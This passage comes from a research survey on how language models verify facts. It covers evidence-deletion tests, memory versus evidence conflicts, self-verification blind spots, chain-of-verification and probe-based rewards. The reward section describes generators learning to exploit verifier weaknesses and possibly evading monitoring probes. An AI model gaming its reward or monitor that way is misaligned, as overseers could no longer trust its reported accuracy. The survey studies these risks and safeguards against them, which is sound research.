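For Llama 3.1 8B on FEVER, $a_0$ is 83.08% and $a_1$ is about 46.70%, so the sensitivity is 1 − 46.70/83.08, or 43.79%. The model keeps about 56% of its original accuracy without the sentences it listed as used. The same calculation for the last round gives a second score, $1 - a_4/a_0$. A third score, the ideal offset, is 1 minus the average accuracy over the four rounds.

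The table gives results on FEVER. The accuracies after deletion were calculated from the published scores. The last two rows are versions of Llama 3.1 8B that Deng and colleagues trained on FEVER.

| Verifier | Accuracy with full list | After one deletion | After four | Immediate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 43.79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 39.3% | 19.0% | 54.91% |
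| Qwen2.5 32B | 83.2% | 27.5% | 3.8% | 66.95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% | 75.15% |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 85.8% | 85.6% | 10.75% |
| Llama, REAL | 95.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 99.06% |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on claims with their evidence and correct labels, produced the most accurate verifier but also the one least affected by removing the evidence. Anyone choosing between the last two rows by accuracy alone would therefore pick the wrong verifier for work that requires checkable evidence.

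REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning) adds a second version of each training example. In the first version, the model sees the full list $S$ and must return the correct label $l^*$ and evidence $E^*$ for the claim $c$. In the second, the evidence has gone, leaving $S_{\text{abl}}$, and the model must return NEI and cite nothing. The training loss penalises failures on both:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(l^*, E^* \mid c, S) - \log P(\text{NEI}, \varnothing \mid c, S_{\text{abl}})$$

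This works only if the second list lacks evidence, but FEVER's annotators had marked enough evidence for each claim, not all of it. Deng and colleagues therefore had three other language models look for the rest, and added the sentences that most of them chose. Without this step, the trained model was about as sensitive. But on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the share of verdicts that were right and came with at least one correct evidence sentence fell from 85% to 67%.

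The new behaviour carried over to subjects outside the training data. On scientific, climate and COVID-19 claims, REAL's immediate sensitivity was between 92% and 96%, compared with 4% to 10% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy was about the same on two of the three sets, but on the climate claims it was 74.9% with REAL and 84.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. The climate evidence is made up of separate sentences from several sources, and a model trained to abstain may do so too readily when no single sentence settles the claim.

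### Other explanations for an unchanged verdict

Deng and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence. Gemini and Qwen2.5 32B lost nearly all their correct verdicts within four rounds, and even Llama lost about two-thirds.

Some of the unchanged verdicts may also have been legitimate. Llama's first citations included only 69% of the annotated evidence, so the remaining list often still contained some of it, and possibly evidence the annotators had missed. If a later answer cited nothing, or cited a sentence that wasn't in the list, the program had nothing to delete. However, leftover evidence can't explain the gap between the two fine-tuned models, because their first citations covered almost the same share of the annotated evidence, 85% and 86%.

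The choice of training labels more likely explains that gap. Deng and colleagues left NEI claims out of the study, so ordinary fine-tuning apparently included no cases where NEI was the right answer. A model trained this way will tend to choose "supported" or "refuted" whatever the input. The wording of FEVER's claims also makes it easy to choose between those two labels. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, given only the claims and these two labels, was right 79% of the time. The fine-tuned Llama model's 86% without its cited evidence may therefore come as much from phrases like "did not" as from remembered facts. A fairer comparison would include ordinary fine-tuning on data with genuine NEI claims.

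Deng and colleagues found some signs in the untrained Llama model's activations that memory plays a role. As evidence was removed, the activations moved towards those the model had when it judged the claim with no evidence at all. But the input was also becoming more like the no-evidence input, so some of that movement would be expected anyway. The REAL model's activations moved less.

Because the test leaves out NEI claims, it also can't show how REAL handles actual retrieval failures, where the list contains related pages that don't settle the claim. The models are also small or date from 2025 or earlier, though a newer model, Qwen 3.5 9B, has shown related behaviour. It still gave some verdicts other than NEI when Pavlíček and colleagues withheld the annotators' evidence in their fixed-packet tests.

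### When the evidence contradicts memory

Deleting evidence shows whether a verdict depends on it, but not whether a model follows the evidence or its own prior answer when they conflict. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on such conflicts in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They first asked each model about a claim without evidence. If its answer was wrong, they gave it the real evidence. If its answer was right, they gave it false evidence, which GPT-4o had made by altering names or meanings in the real evidence.

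| Model | Kept a right verdict against false evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict with real evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 52% |
| Qwen3 32B | 51% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31% | 34% |

GPT-4o mini gave up 60% of its right verdicts when shown false evidence but only 27% of its wrong ones when shown the original evidence, as calculated from the published error rates. It therefore followed the evidence only some of the time. The gap may exist because the false evidence was more direct, since a language model had rewritten it to contradict the original. Claims that a model gets wrong from memory are also likely to be harder, with evidence that is harder to interpret. Within the Llama 3 family, the 70-billion-parameter model best balanced its memory and the evidence.

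Sun and colleagues also collected true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that all the models got wrong without evidence. When given Wikipedia's sources for these events, Llama 3 8B rejected only 3% of the claims, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still rejected 74%. Because every claim was true, Llama's low rejection rate could partly reflect a tendency to accept claims that come with evidence.

Tests with artificial evidence can exaggerate how poorly language models use evidence. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) collected 5,490 pairs of real claims and web passages. Half of the passages their search returned did not settle the claim or took no clear position. Passages that supported a claim contradicted Llama 3.1 8B's own verdict 58% of the time, compared with 97% in CounterFact, an artificial dataset. Despite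 this conflict, the two models tested rarely moved away from what the real passages showed, whereas they often did when artificial evidence refuted a claim. Llama was more likely to follow a refuting passage if it came from a fact-checking site, and less likely if it was long.

Models that grade answers have the same difficulty with reference answers. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes tests in which researchers replaced the reference with a different answer. The judging models often graded by what they had learned in training rather than by the replacement. These errors almost disappeared when the replacement matched that training, so the judges could grade against a reference but often did not when the two conflicted. A judge trained before the Paris Olympics might therefore mark "Paris" wrong as the latest Summer host, even when the reference answer is "Paris".

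### Long inputs and evidence in the middle

A verifier can also miss evidence because of where it appears. Bernardelle and colleagues placed the annotated evidence at 11 positions in inputs of about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, and filled the rest with text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. Accuracy generally fell as the input got longer, and it was usually higher when the evidence was at the beginning or end than in the middle.

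The table shows accuracy on FEVEROUS. The last three columns give the worst result over the four input lengths.

| Model | No evidence | Evidence only | Evidence first | Evidence in the middle | Evidence last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 82% | 69% | 52% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 82% | 83% | 71% | 79% |
| Qwen3 32B | 64% | 82% | 80% | 76% | 70% |

Qwen2.5 7B scored close to chance when the evidence was in the middle of the longest input, ten points lower than with no evidence. The larger models did better, although Qwen3 32B's lowest score came when the evidence was at the end.

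Pages from a real search may distract a model more than an article about llamas, because they are about the right subject and so are harder to recognise as irrelevant. However, passing whole documents worked well for the AIC CTU team. Putting the most relevant passages first is a sensible compromise. A team can also rerun the claim with the passages reordered, since a verdict that changes with the order does not reliably reflect the evidence.

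### Test claims that models already know

Memory also affects the scores of systems that search the web. Testing on newer claims, as in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, reduces this effect, but He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* that some of it remains.

They gathered 901 claims that fact-checkers had reviewed between October and December 2025 and asked six models to write a fact-check of each from memory. If the evidence in a model's fact-check closely resembled the evidence in the published one, they counted the claim as potentially contaminated for that model. The share of such claims ranged from 17% for GPT-5.2 to 29% for Qwen3.5 122B. The method is approximate because two of its three similarity measures agreed with human judges on only 76% and 82% of a sample.

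Many of the new claims could be checked against older facts. One was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, which had happened in Scarborough in 2022. Another was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. A model can reject this claim if it knows that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30.

All six models then checked the claims with web search. Gemini 3 Flash had a macro-F1 of 61.2 on the claims it could check from memory and 49.9 on the rest, the largest drop of the six. It ranked first on its familiar claims, while GPT-5.2 ranked first on its unfamiliar ones. The differences for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were small enough to be due to chance. Memory may not be the whole cause, because older and better-known facts are also easier to find on the web.

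A model's prior knowledge can also influence its search. Qwen3.5 122B switched to a new line of inquiry 0.89 times per claim on familiar claims, compared with 1.24 times on unfamiliar ones. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied HerO, the system that searches using an imaginary fact-check. They had Llama 3.1 write supporting, refuting and neutral versions of the fact-check, and about half of the evidence that each version retrieved was unique to it. Llama sometimes refused to write the supporting version for a claim it judged false, which biases the search towards refutation. The final verdicts hardly changed, though. That could mean that each search found adequate evidence, or that the verdicts did not depend much on the evidence.

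### Should a verifier use what it remembers?

Researchers disagree about whether a verifier's use of memory is a fault. Deng and colleagues want a verdict to depend on the evidence cited for it. A reader can then open the source and look for a mistake, but can't inspect a fact stored in a model's weights. Stored facts also go out of date. Schuster and colleagues gave this as a reason for building VitaminC, and used the current US president as an example.

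Others treat memory as useful information. Vazhentsev and colleagues built INTRA to judge claims from a model's stored knowledge alone, and Sun and colleagues count it as a success when a model keeps a right verdict despite false evidence. If $P$ is the share of right verdicts a model keeps against false evidence, and $C$ is the share of wrong ones it corrects with real evidence, their summary score is

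$$\text{Margin} = C + P - 1$$

A verifier scores zero if it always follows the evidence ($C = 1$, $P = 0$) or always relies on its memory ($C = 0$, $P = 1$). To score above zero, it must use both sources and have some ability to tell which one is right.

Sun and colleagues propose a way to choose between the evidence and the model's memory. They prompt the model for a verdict several times with evidence and several times without, and use the verdict from memory only if it is clearly more stable. With five runs of each, Llama 3 8B averaged 62.1% over true and false evidence, compared with 58.1% for the best alternative they tested on that model. But the average weights true and false evidence equally, and most searches would return a much smaller share of false evidence. The method would also accept a falsehood that the model repeats consistently.

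A verifier has the strongest reason to rely only on the evidence when it is checking whether a text agrees with a particular source, such as a contract or a medical record. If the source gets the title of the album *1989* wrong, a verifier that knows the album may accept a summary that corrects the title, even though the summary no longer matches the source. Evidence should also decide claims about recent events and any verdict that a newspaper will publish about a named person. Even in these cases, the verifier needs some background knowledge, for instance that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United.

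A model's memory is more useful for screening large numbers of claims before a search, or for questioning a page that someone may have planted to mislead. A mistaken suspicion here leads only to an extra search, as long as nobody treats it as a final verdict.

Requiring a model to cite evidence doesn't ensure that its verdict depends on that evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues accepted a "supported" or "refuted" verdict only if the model had given at least one passage the same rating, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. This rule catches some verdicts that lack evidence, but a model could still reach its verdict from memory and then find a passage that seems to fit.

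A system could instead report the two judgements separately. If the only passage found doesn't name the fields of Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes, the system could return NEI for the claim that both were in physics and add that, from memory, the claim is probably false. An editor would then know to look for a source on the second prize.

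## What changes when a model checks its own claims?

A journalist who checks a politician's claim usually has different sources and interests from the politician. Both may believe the same myth, but the politician's mistake about a date doesn't by itself make the journalist more likely to get that date wrong. Classical fact verification relies on this independence. Researchers measure the share of errors a checker misses in one set of claims, and they expect it to miss about the same share in similar claims by other writers.

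In self-verification, the same weights produce a claim and judge it, so the model is most likely to miss the kinds of errors it makes when writing.

### How shared errors add up

Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong, and a checker misses 20% of the errors in text it didn't write. If the checker's mistakes are independent of the model's, 2% of all answers are wrong and still pass the check.

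Now suppose the model checks itself, and the odds of missing an error are four times as high. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a miss rate of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by four gives odds of 1, which is a miss rate of 50%. With $m$ as the original miss rate and $k$ as the odds ratio, the new miss rate is

$$m' = \frac{k\,m}{1 - m + k\,m}$$

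The table applies this to 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. The ratios 2.32 and 8.53 are the lowest and highest from the study of medical image questions described below.

| Odds ratio | Errors missed | Wrong answers that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 20% | 20 |
| 2.32 | 37% | 37 |
| 4 | 50% | 50 |
| 8.53 | 68% | 68 |

Even at an odds ratio of 4, self-verification catches half of the errors, which may justify the cost of a second call to the model. The larger danger is that a developer measures the 20% miss rate on other people's errors and then promises users that only 2% of answers will be wrong, when 5% will be.

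### Recognising a fact and producing it

Self-verification can help because recognising a fact may be easier than producing it. Many people who couldn't name the capital of Australia would pick Canberra from a list. A language model also has a simpler task when it checks an answer, because it chooses between "true" and "false" rather than among the huge number of possible answers to an open question.

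*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls this difference the factual generation-verification gap. The paper distinguishes it from the gap in computation, where checking a solution can take far fewer steps than finding one, and from the gap in taste, where a reader can recognise good prose without being able to write it.

They measure generation by the average probability that the model gives the right answer, $U_G$. For verification, let $A$ be the probability that the model accepts a right answer, $R$ the probability that it rejects a wrong one, and $\alpha$ the share of proposed answers that are wrong. Then

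$$U_V = (1-\alpha)A + \alpha R, \qquad U_V' = U_V - \max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)$$

The second formula subtracts the score a verifier could get by always giving the more common verdict. If 10% of the proposed answers are wrong, a verifier that accepts everything has a $U_V$ of 0.9 and a $U_V'$ of zero.

When a model checks its own answers, $\alpha$ is its own error rate, $1 - U_G$. Davidson and colleagues write $U_{SV}$ for the verification score in this case and define the gap as

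$$\Delta = U_{SV} - U_G$$

For example, if a model answers 60% of questions correctly, accepts 90% of its right answers and rejects 40% of its wrong ones, its $U_{SV}$ is 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70 and its gap is 0.10. The gap can mislead when the questions are hard. A model that answers only 10% correctly and rejects everything it writes would have a gap of 0.80, although its verdicts don't show which answers are right.

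### How the gap opens and closes

People outside the laboratory that trained a commercial model can't tell how often a particular fact appeared in its training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore invented 150 facts and wrote ten sentences expressing each. One invented fact was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on these sentences, two each from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The training sentences didn't include any of the test questions.

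In every model, verification improved before generation. For a time, a model could judge statements about the cure well above chance but could almost never name the cure when asked. This gap usually closed with more training, though it persisted throughout in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, did not indicate when the gap opened or closed.

The researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. A model may therefore be able to check a fact it can no longer recall, and self-verification should be most useful in such cases.

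In the third experiment, after training on sentences that named a new cure, the models gave the new cure when asked but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. It probably arises because the new sentences never said that the old ones were false, and real news seldom does either. A self-check might therefore approve an outdated sentence even when the model would give the current answer to a direct question.

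To see whether large commercial models behave similarly, researchers tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models on share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The web has plenty of text about share prices but very little about old lottery draws. The models could neither produce nor verify the facts with the least coverage. With more coverage, they could verify facts more reliably than they could produce them, and with the most coverage they could do both. More reasoning before the answer didn't close the gap between verifying and producing.

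For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose two people disagree about a score and ask the model to check each version separately. If the two verdicts are independent, the probabilities are as follows.

| Verdicts | Probability |
|---|---|
| Accepts only the right score | 70.4% |
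| Accepts only the wrong score | 2.4% |
| Accepts both | 9.6% |
| Rejects both | 17.6% |

Asking a model about rival answers is therefore more informative than asking about one. If the model accepts both, a program can detect that it needs outside evidence. The same test could also reveal some outdated facts. But the researchers supplied the wrong answers in these experiments, so the results show that recognition can be easier than recall, not how well a model recognises its own mistakes.

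### Six models and their own wrong answers

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested self-checking with questions about medical images. Six open models, including general models such as Qwen3-VL 8B and medical ones such as MedGemma 1.5 4B, answered questions from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a new conversation, where it saw the image and the question but not the reference answer. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and 48.5% of all their verdicts were wrong.

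A checker that accepts nearly everything will accept its own errors too, so these figures alone don't show that models are more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models. Jin and colleagues therefore had each of six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model had written them. Their statistical analysis adjusted for differences in how often each checker accepted answers and how easily each model's errors were accepted. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53.

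When a model misses its own errors more often than other models' errors, the main reason may be that it can't spot a mistake when it doesn't know the right answer. Its own errors all come from questions it got wrong, whereas other models' errors include some on questions it can answer. Adjusting for how lenient each checker is overall doesn't remove this difference. The gap need not come from a bias toward its own answers or toward a familiar writing style.

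Two further tests fit this explanation. When models that had answered a question wrong answered it again without seeing their first answer, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time, so hiding the first answer did little to make the second independent. Jin and colleagues also replaced each image with a similar one from the same dataset. The models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the right ones. The image influenced their verdicts somewhat but did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

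A narrower question worked better. If the model's first answer places a shadow in the left lung and its second places it in the right, the program asks only which side the shadow is on. A fresh copy of the model replies from the image without seeing either earlier answer, and that reply determines whether the first answer stands. In a trial, the check caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers and overturned 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones. Jin and colleagues developed the approach into a method called MirageCheck, which cut wrong acceptances by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that also kept the first answer hidden.

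The method works only when the second attempt differs from the first and the image contains the information needed to choose between them. A text-only model checking a fact from memory has no comparable source to re-examine. The acceptance rates may not apply to text-only checking either, because in five of the models they were 22 to 34 points higher on medical image questions than on general ones.

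### Is the problem authorship or plausibility?

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (April 2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues showed Gemma 3 27B several wrong answers to each of 1,929 trivia questions. Some were the model's own errors, and GPT-4o wrote the others. Whether the model accepted an answer depended strongly on how plausible the answer was.

| Wrong answer | Share accepted |
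|---|---|
| The model's own | 59% |
| A plausible alternative | 31% |
| On the right topic but clearly wrong | 11% |
| From an unrelated subject | 2% |

The model accepted at least 97% of right answers in every condition, so it wasn't simply accepting fewer answers of every kind. In one place, Kumaran and colleagues attribute the high acceptance rate to the difficulty of the judgement, and in another they call it a bias specific to answers the model wrote itself.

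These numbers don't show which reading is right, because the rows cover different questions. The model's own errors come only from questions it got wrong, while the planted answers cover all the questions, most of which it could answer. In the larger set from which these questions came, it was right 75.5% of the time. If it accepted plausible planted answers to 22% of the questions it could answer and 59% of those it couldn't, the average would be about 31%, matching the observed rate without any preference for its own answers. A fairer test would plant plausible wrong answers only on questions the model had already got wrong.

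A model's own errors pass its checks more often whether the cause is authorship or missing knowledge, so the cause doesn't matter for estimating how many errors will get through. It does matter for choosing a remedy. Hiding authorship from the model might help if authorship were the problem, but a model that lacks the relevant knowledge needs evidence, or its claims need to be checked by a model that knows different things.

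Another result suggests that models that write more accurately are also better at finding errors. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested 14 models on HaluCheck, a benchmark of texts with planted errors, and measured how accurately each model described people, places and other subjects from Chinese Wikipedia. Models that made fewer false statements in these descriptions were better at finding the exact words that were false in Chinese texts, with a correlation of 0.83. Qiu and colleagues think both tasks draw on the same stored facts.

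This is compatible with own-error dependence. Knowing more helps a model catch planted errors, but the errors it still makes tend to be about facts it doesn't know. A strong model could therefore miss a larger share of its own errors than a weak one and still be the better choice. For example, a model that gets 10% of answers wrong and misses half of those errors lets through wrong answers 5% of the time, while one that gets 30% wrong and misses 30% of those errors does so 9% of the time.

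### Checking by another model family

A developer can reduce the overlap by having a different model do the checking. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared self-verification with checking by other models from the same family, such as Qwen3, and by models from other families. They used 37 models and nine sets of problems. Their measure, verifier gain, estimates how much accuracy would improve if a program kept asking for new answers until the verifier accepted one:

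$$\text{Gain} = P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) - P(\text{right})$$

In the earlier invented example, 90% of answers are right. If the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, 97.7% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 7.7 points. If it accepts 50% of wrong answers, as in the self-verification case, the gain falls to 4.5 points. The real gain will be lower for questions where the model gives the same wrong answer every time, because asking again doesn't produce a better one.

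Lu and colleagues found that verification helped least when a model checked its own solutions and most when it checked solutions from a different model family. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Similarity seemed to matter as well as family, since models accepted each other's errors more often when their solutions were more alike.

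In two generations of Qwen models, training for reasoning reduced the gain from self-verification and increased the gain from checking other families' work. One reason may be that reasoning models already check themselves as they write, so a separate self-check repeats work they have already done. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

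These problems included Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, school mathematics and science exams, and most did not depend on recalling facts. A few simple rules are enough to check a finished Sudoku, however long it took to solve, whereas checking who directed a film takes much the same knowledge as naming the director. Lu and colleagues found smaller gains on tasks that depend on knowledge than on logic and mathematics. Results from mathematics therefore probably overstate how much self-verification helps with factual claims.

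In *Hard2Verify*, a study of mathematical reasoning (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), people with advanced training graded 1,860 steps in solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written for recent competition problems. Each model then graded its own steps. For most problems, the share of steps a model graded correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. Marking every step as right would have made the two shares equal, so on those problems the models must have flagged more wrong steps than right ones.

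Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught errors least often in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's low rate on its own work may reflect errors that were harder to see rather than a specific difficulty with checking itself. Any study of how well models catch their own errors needs this kind of comparison, because a strong model's mistakes can be hard for any model to catch.

Choosing a checker from another model family doesn't make its errors fully independent of the generator's, because companies train their models on much of the same text. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were both over 90% accurate on share prices, but failed on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict. Pavlíček and colleagues also found heavy overlap in fact-checking verdicts, but Tan and colleagues found that a larger model from another family seldom repeated the first model's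 consistent errors. A developer can measure the overlap by collecting a few hundred of the generator's known errors and counting how many each candidate checker accepts. This count is more informative than a checker's average accuracy or which company made it.

### Chain-of-verification and self-correction

In self-correction, a model revises its own answer. It must both find an error and replace it with something true. It may rely on memory alone or use new information, such as search results, a program's output or a person's comment.

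Dhuliawala and colleagues proposed chain-of-verification, a structured form of self-correction, to reduce hallucinations. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that test its claims, answers them and revises the draft. For the sentence about Marie Curie, one question might be "In which field did Marie Curie win her 1911 Nobel Prize?" If the model answers "chemistry", it can correct the phrase "both in physics".

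The method can work when the model has stored the right fact but didn't use it in the draft. A narrow question may bring out a fact that the model missed while writing a long biography. Answering the questions without the draft in view is safer, because the model can't copy its earlier mistake. But if the weights contain the error, a fresh question will probably produce it again, as happened in 79% of the cases that Jin and colleagues tested. The answers would then agree with the draft and make it look well checked.

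A question can also be so open that a mismatch means little, as with the one about Katherine Ryan's profession, or it can reveal the answer. A claim that prompts no question goes unchecked, so a model may never test a detail it doesn't recognise as doubtful.

#### Correction from memory

Kumaran and colleagues measured how well a model corrects itself without new evidence. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged each answer and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

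When the model judged its own 1,764 wrong answers, it accepted 68% of them. It changed 856, including nearly all those it had rejected, but only about a third of the new answers were right. Self-correction therefore fixed roughly 15% of the errors. Most of the rest remained because the model had accepted the wrong answer or replaced it with another wrong one.

Some of the gain may come from reasoning rather than checking. The first prompt required a short answer with no reasoning, while the second had no such rule and often produced answers that included reasoning. A model allowed to reason on its first attempt might have done equally well without the self-check. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to apply the same rule on reasoning to both attempts.

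Earlier results on self-correction are mixed. In the studies that Kumaran and colleagues review, telling a model to think again because it might be wrong often lowered accuracy, since models also abandoned right answers. Other methods, such as repeatedly refining a text until the model approves it, led to improvements. The studies used different prompts and tasks, and many were about reasoning problems, where rechecking the steps can reveal a mistake, whereas a short factual answer has no steps to recheck.

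Repeating the self-check can make the results worse. Jin and colleagues had models revise their answers over five rounds, using the verifier's verdict and explanation from each round as feedback for the next. Once the verifier had approved a wrong answer, that feedback gave the model a reason to keep it. Across the five datasets, between 66.9% and 96.0% of initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the verifier's approval, while only 1.5% to 5.9% had been corrected.

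#### Correction with new evidence

Letting a model search changes how it checks its own claims, because the evidence no longer comes from its weights. If it writes a false sentence about the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, it can correct the sentence after retrieving a page about the prize, even if its weights store the same error. The self-check is then ordinary fact verification in which the same model generates and verifies the claim.

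Qiu and colleagues used HaluCheck to compare the effects of web search and reasoning first on five Qwen3 models. Search results improved the models' ability to detect, locate and correct false statements, generally by more than reasoning first did. Weaker models gained more from search than stronger ones, but could still perform worse with it than the best models did without it, probably because weaker models are also worse at choosing and reading the evidence.

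New evidence makes the check less dependent on the generator's memory, but some dependence remains because the model that wrote the false claim may also write the search query and decide which page to trust. A query such as "Marie Curie second Nobel Prize in physics" could bring up pages about her physics prize that seem to confirm the error. A neutral query, or one that another model writes without seeing the answer, should help. The verdict also has to depend on the evidence, and the tests with deleted and altered passages showed that it sometimes doesn't.

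### When the verifier's score becomes a reward

Besides judging text or prompting a revision, a verifier can produce scores that a developer uses to train the generator. In reinforcement learning, a program gives each of a model's outputs a score, called the reward, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If true statements receive higher rewards than false ones, the model should learn to write more true statements and to express doubt about the rest.

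The difficulty is that training raises the verifier's score, which is only a stand-in for truth. Let $p$ be the share of claims that are true, $t$ the share of true claims the verifier accepts and $m$ the share of false claims it accepts. The average reward, with one point for each accepted claim, is

$$\text{Reward} = p\,t + (1-p)\,m$$

A generator can raise this reward by making more of its claims true, which increases $p$, or by making false claims that the verifier is more likely to accept, which increases $m$. Suppose 80% of claims are true, and the verifier accepts 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The reward is 0.80. If training shifts the false claims towards ones that the verifier accepts 80% of the time, the reward rises to 0.92, even though 20% of claims are still false.

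This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the training method strengthens whatever scored well, including some false statements. If a verifier relies on shared words, the generator may learn to copy phrases from the source around a false detail. If unsupported claims lower the score, the generator may learn to leave out dates and names or to write less, as when the FAITH method produced very short biographies.

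Using a model's own verdicts as its training reward can also teach it to make more of the false claims it fails to detect. If the model accepted its own false statement about Marie Curie, for example, it would be rewarded and become more likely to repeat the statement. Classical fact verification doesn't create this feedback, because it checks claims from people such as politicians, who aren't trained on the verifier's verdicts.

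#### Features as Rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B with scores from its own activations. Checking every claim with a large model and a web search would have been expensive, so they used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search only to create labelled examples. They then trained probes to predict Gemini's labels from the activations of the original Gemma model.

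The system works in these steps:

1. Gemma writes a long answer to a question on a subject such as history or biology.
2. One probe marks the spans that make factual claims, and another estimates which of them are false.
3. For each suspect claim, Gemma decides whether to keep it, withdraw it or correct it, and writes a short comment.
4. Another probe estimates whether the withdrawal or correction deals with the error. This estimate is the main part of the reward.
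5. Reinforcement learning makes comments that earn high rewards more likely.

The reward also depends on whether the original Gemma model judges the comment to be readable and on topic. Without that condition, the generator might find strange text that happened to score well on the probe.

The complete system, a trained model with a monitor attached, reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original model. Comments that corrected or withdrew a false claim accounted for 13 points of this. Another 35 points came from inserting the comments into the answer as the model wrote it, after which it made fewer errors in the rest of the text. The remaining 10 points came from the trained model writing fewer false claims in its first draft, so using that model alone would give only a 10% reduction.

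The original, untrained model also improved, with a reduction of roughly 31%, when Prasad and colleagues attached the monitor and inserted its comments. So much of the benefit came from pointing out doubtful claims at the right moment. The monitor still missed 44% of the false claims, and the model mishandled 42% of those the monitor caught.

Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps, and estimated that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

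#### Did the generator learn to please the probe?

As one precaution, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text. If they had used the trained model's activations, training could have changed those activations to raise the score without improving the text. With a frozen copy, the trained model can influence the score only through the words it writes.

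Without inserted comments, the trained model made an average of 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it hadn't reduced its errors by making fewer claims. With inserted comments, the number fell to 59.1, which could account for a small part of the 58%. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini picked the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard tests barely changed.

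These checks make crude cheating unlikely, but they can't rule out subtler kinds. Gemini 2.5 Pro both labeled the probes' training data and graded the final results, using much the same prompts and tools. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the probes could learn to accept it, the generator could learn to write it, and the final evaluation would count it as true. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, which reduces this risk. They also say that with more training, evading the probe might eventually become easier for the model than being accurate.

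Selecting among finished answers creates a weaker version of the same pressure. The 58% result used the comment that the reward probes scored highest out of 32 for each suspect claim. Comparing more candidates raises the chance that one of them contains an error that the probe mistakenly scores highly. In these tests, the share of successful comments kept rising up to 256 candidates, so this risk had not yet outweighed the benefit of having more candidates.

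A developer who trains a model against a verifier should therefore keep a second verifier out of training and compare the two scores as training proceeds. If the training verifier's score keeps rising but people who check a random sample of claims against sources find no improvement, the generator is probably learning to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. The sample should include claims the verifier accepted, since the errors it missed would be among them.

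## How well do language models check public claims on the open web?

FEVER's scoring treats one copy of Wikipedia as the truth, but a search of the open web can return mistakes, propaganda and text that a language model has just written. A verifier that relies on a false page will reach the wrong verdict. The search may also find nothing useful, especially on the day a claim starts to spread.

### Claims that nobody has refuted yet

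*Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) raised this lack of evidence as an objection to the classical design. Misinformation tends to appear when credible information is scarce, for example in the first hours after an attack. A classical system refutes a claim by finding text that contradicts it, but that text may not exist for a new falsehood. The paper compares these systems with professional fact-checkers and concludes that the systems cannot refute most false claims as the professionals do.

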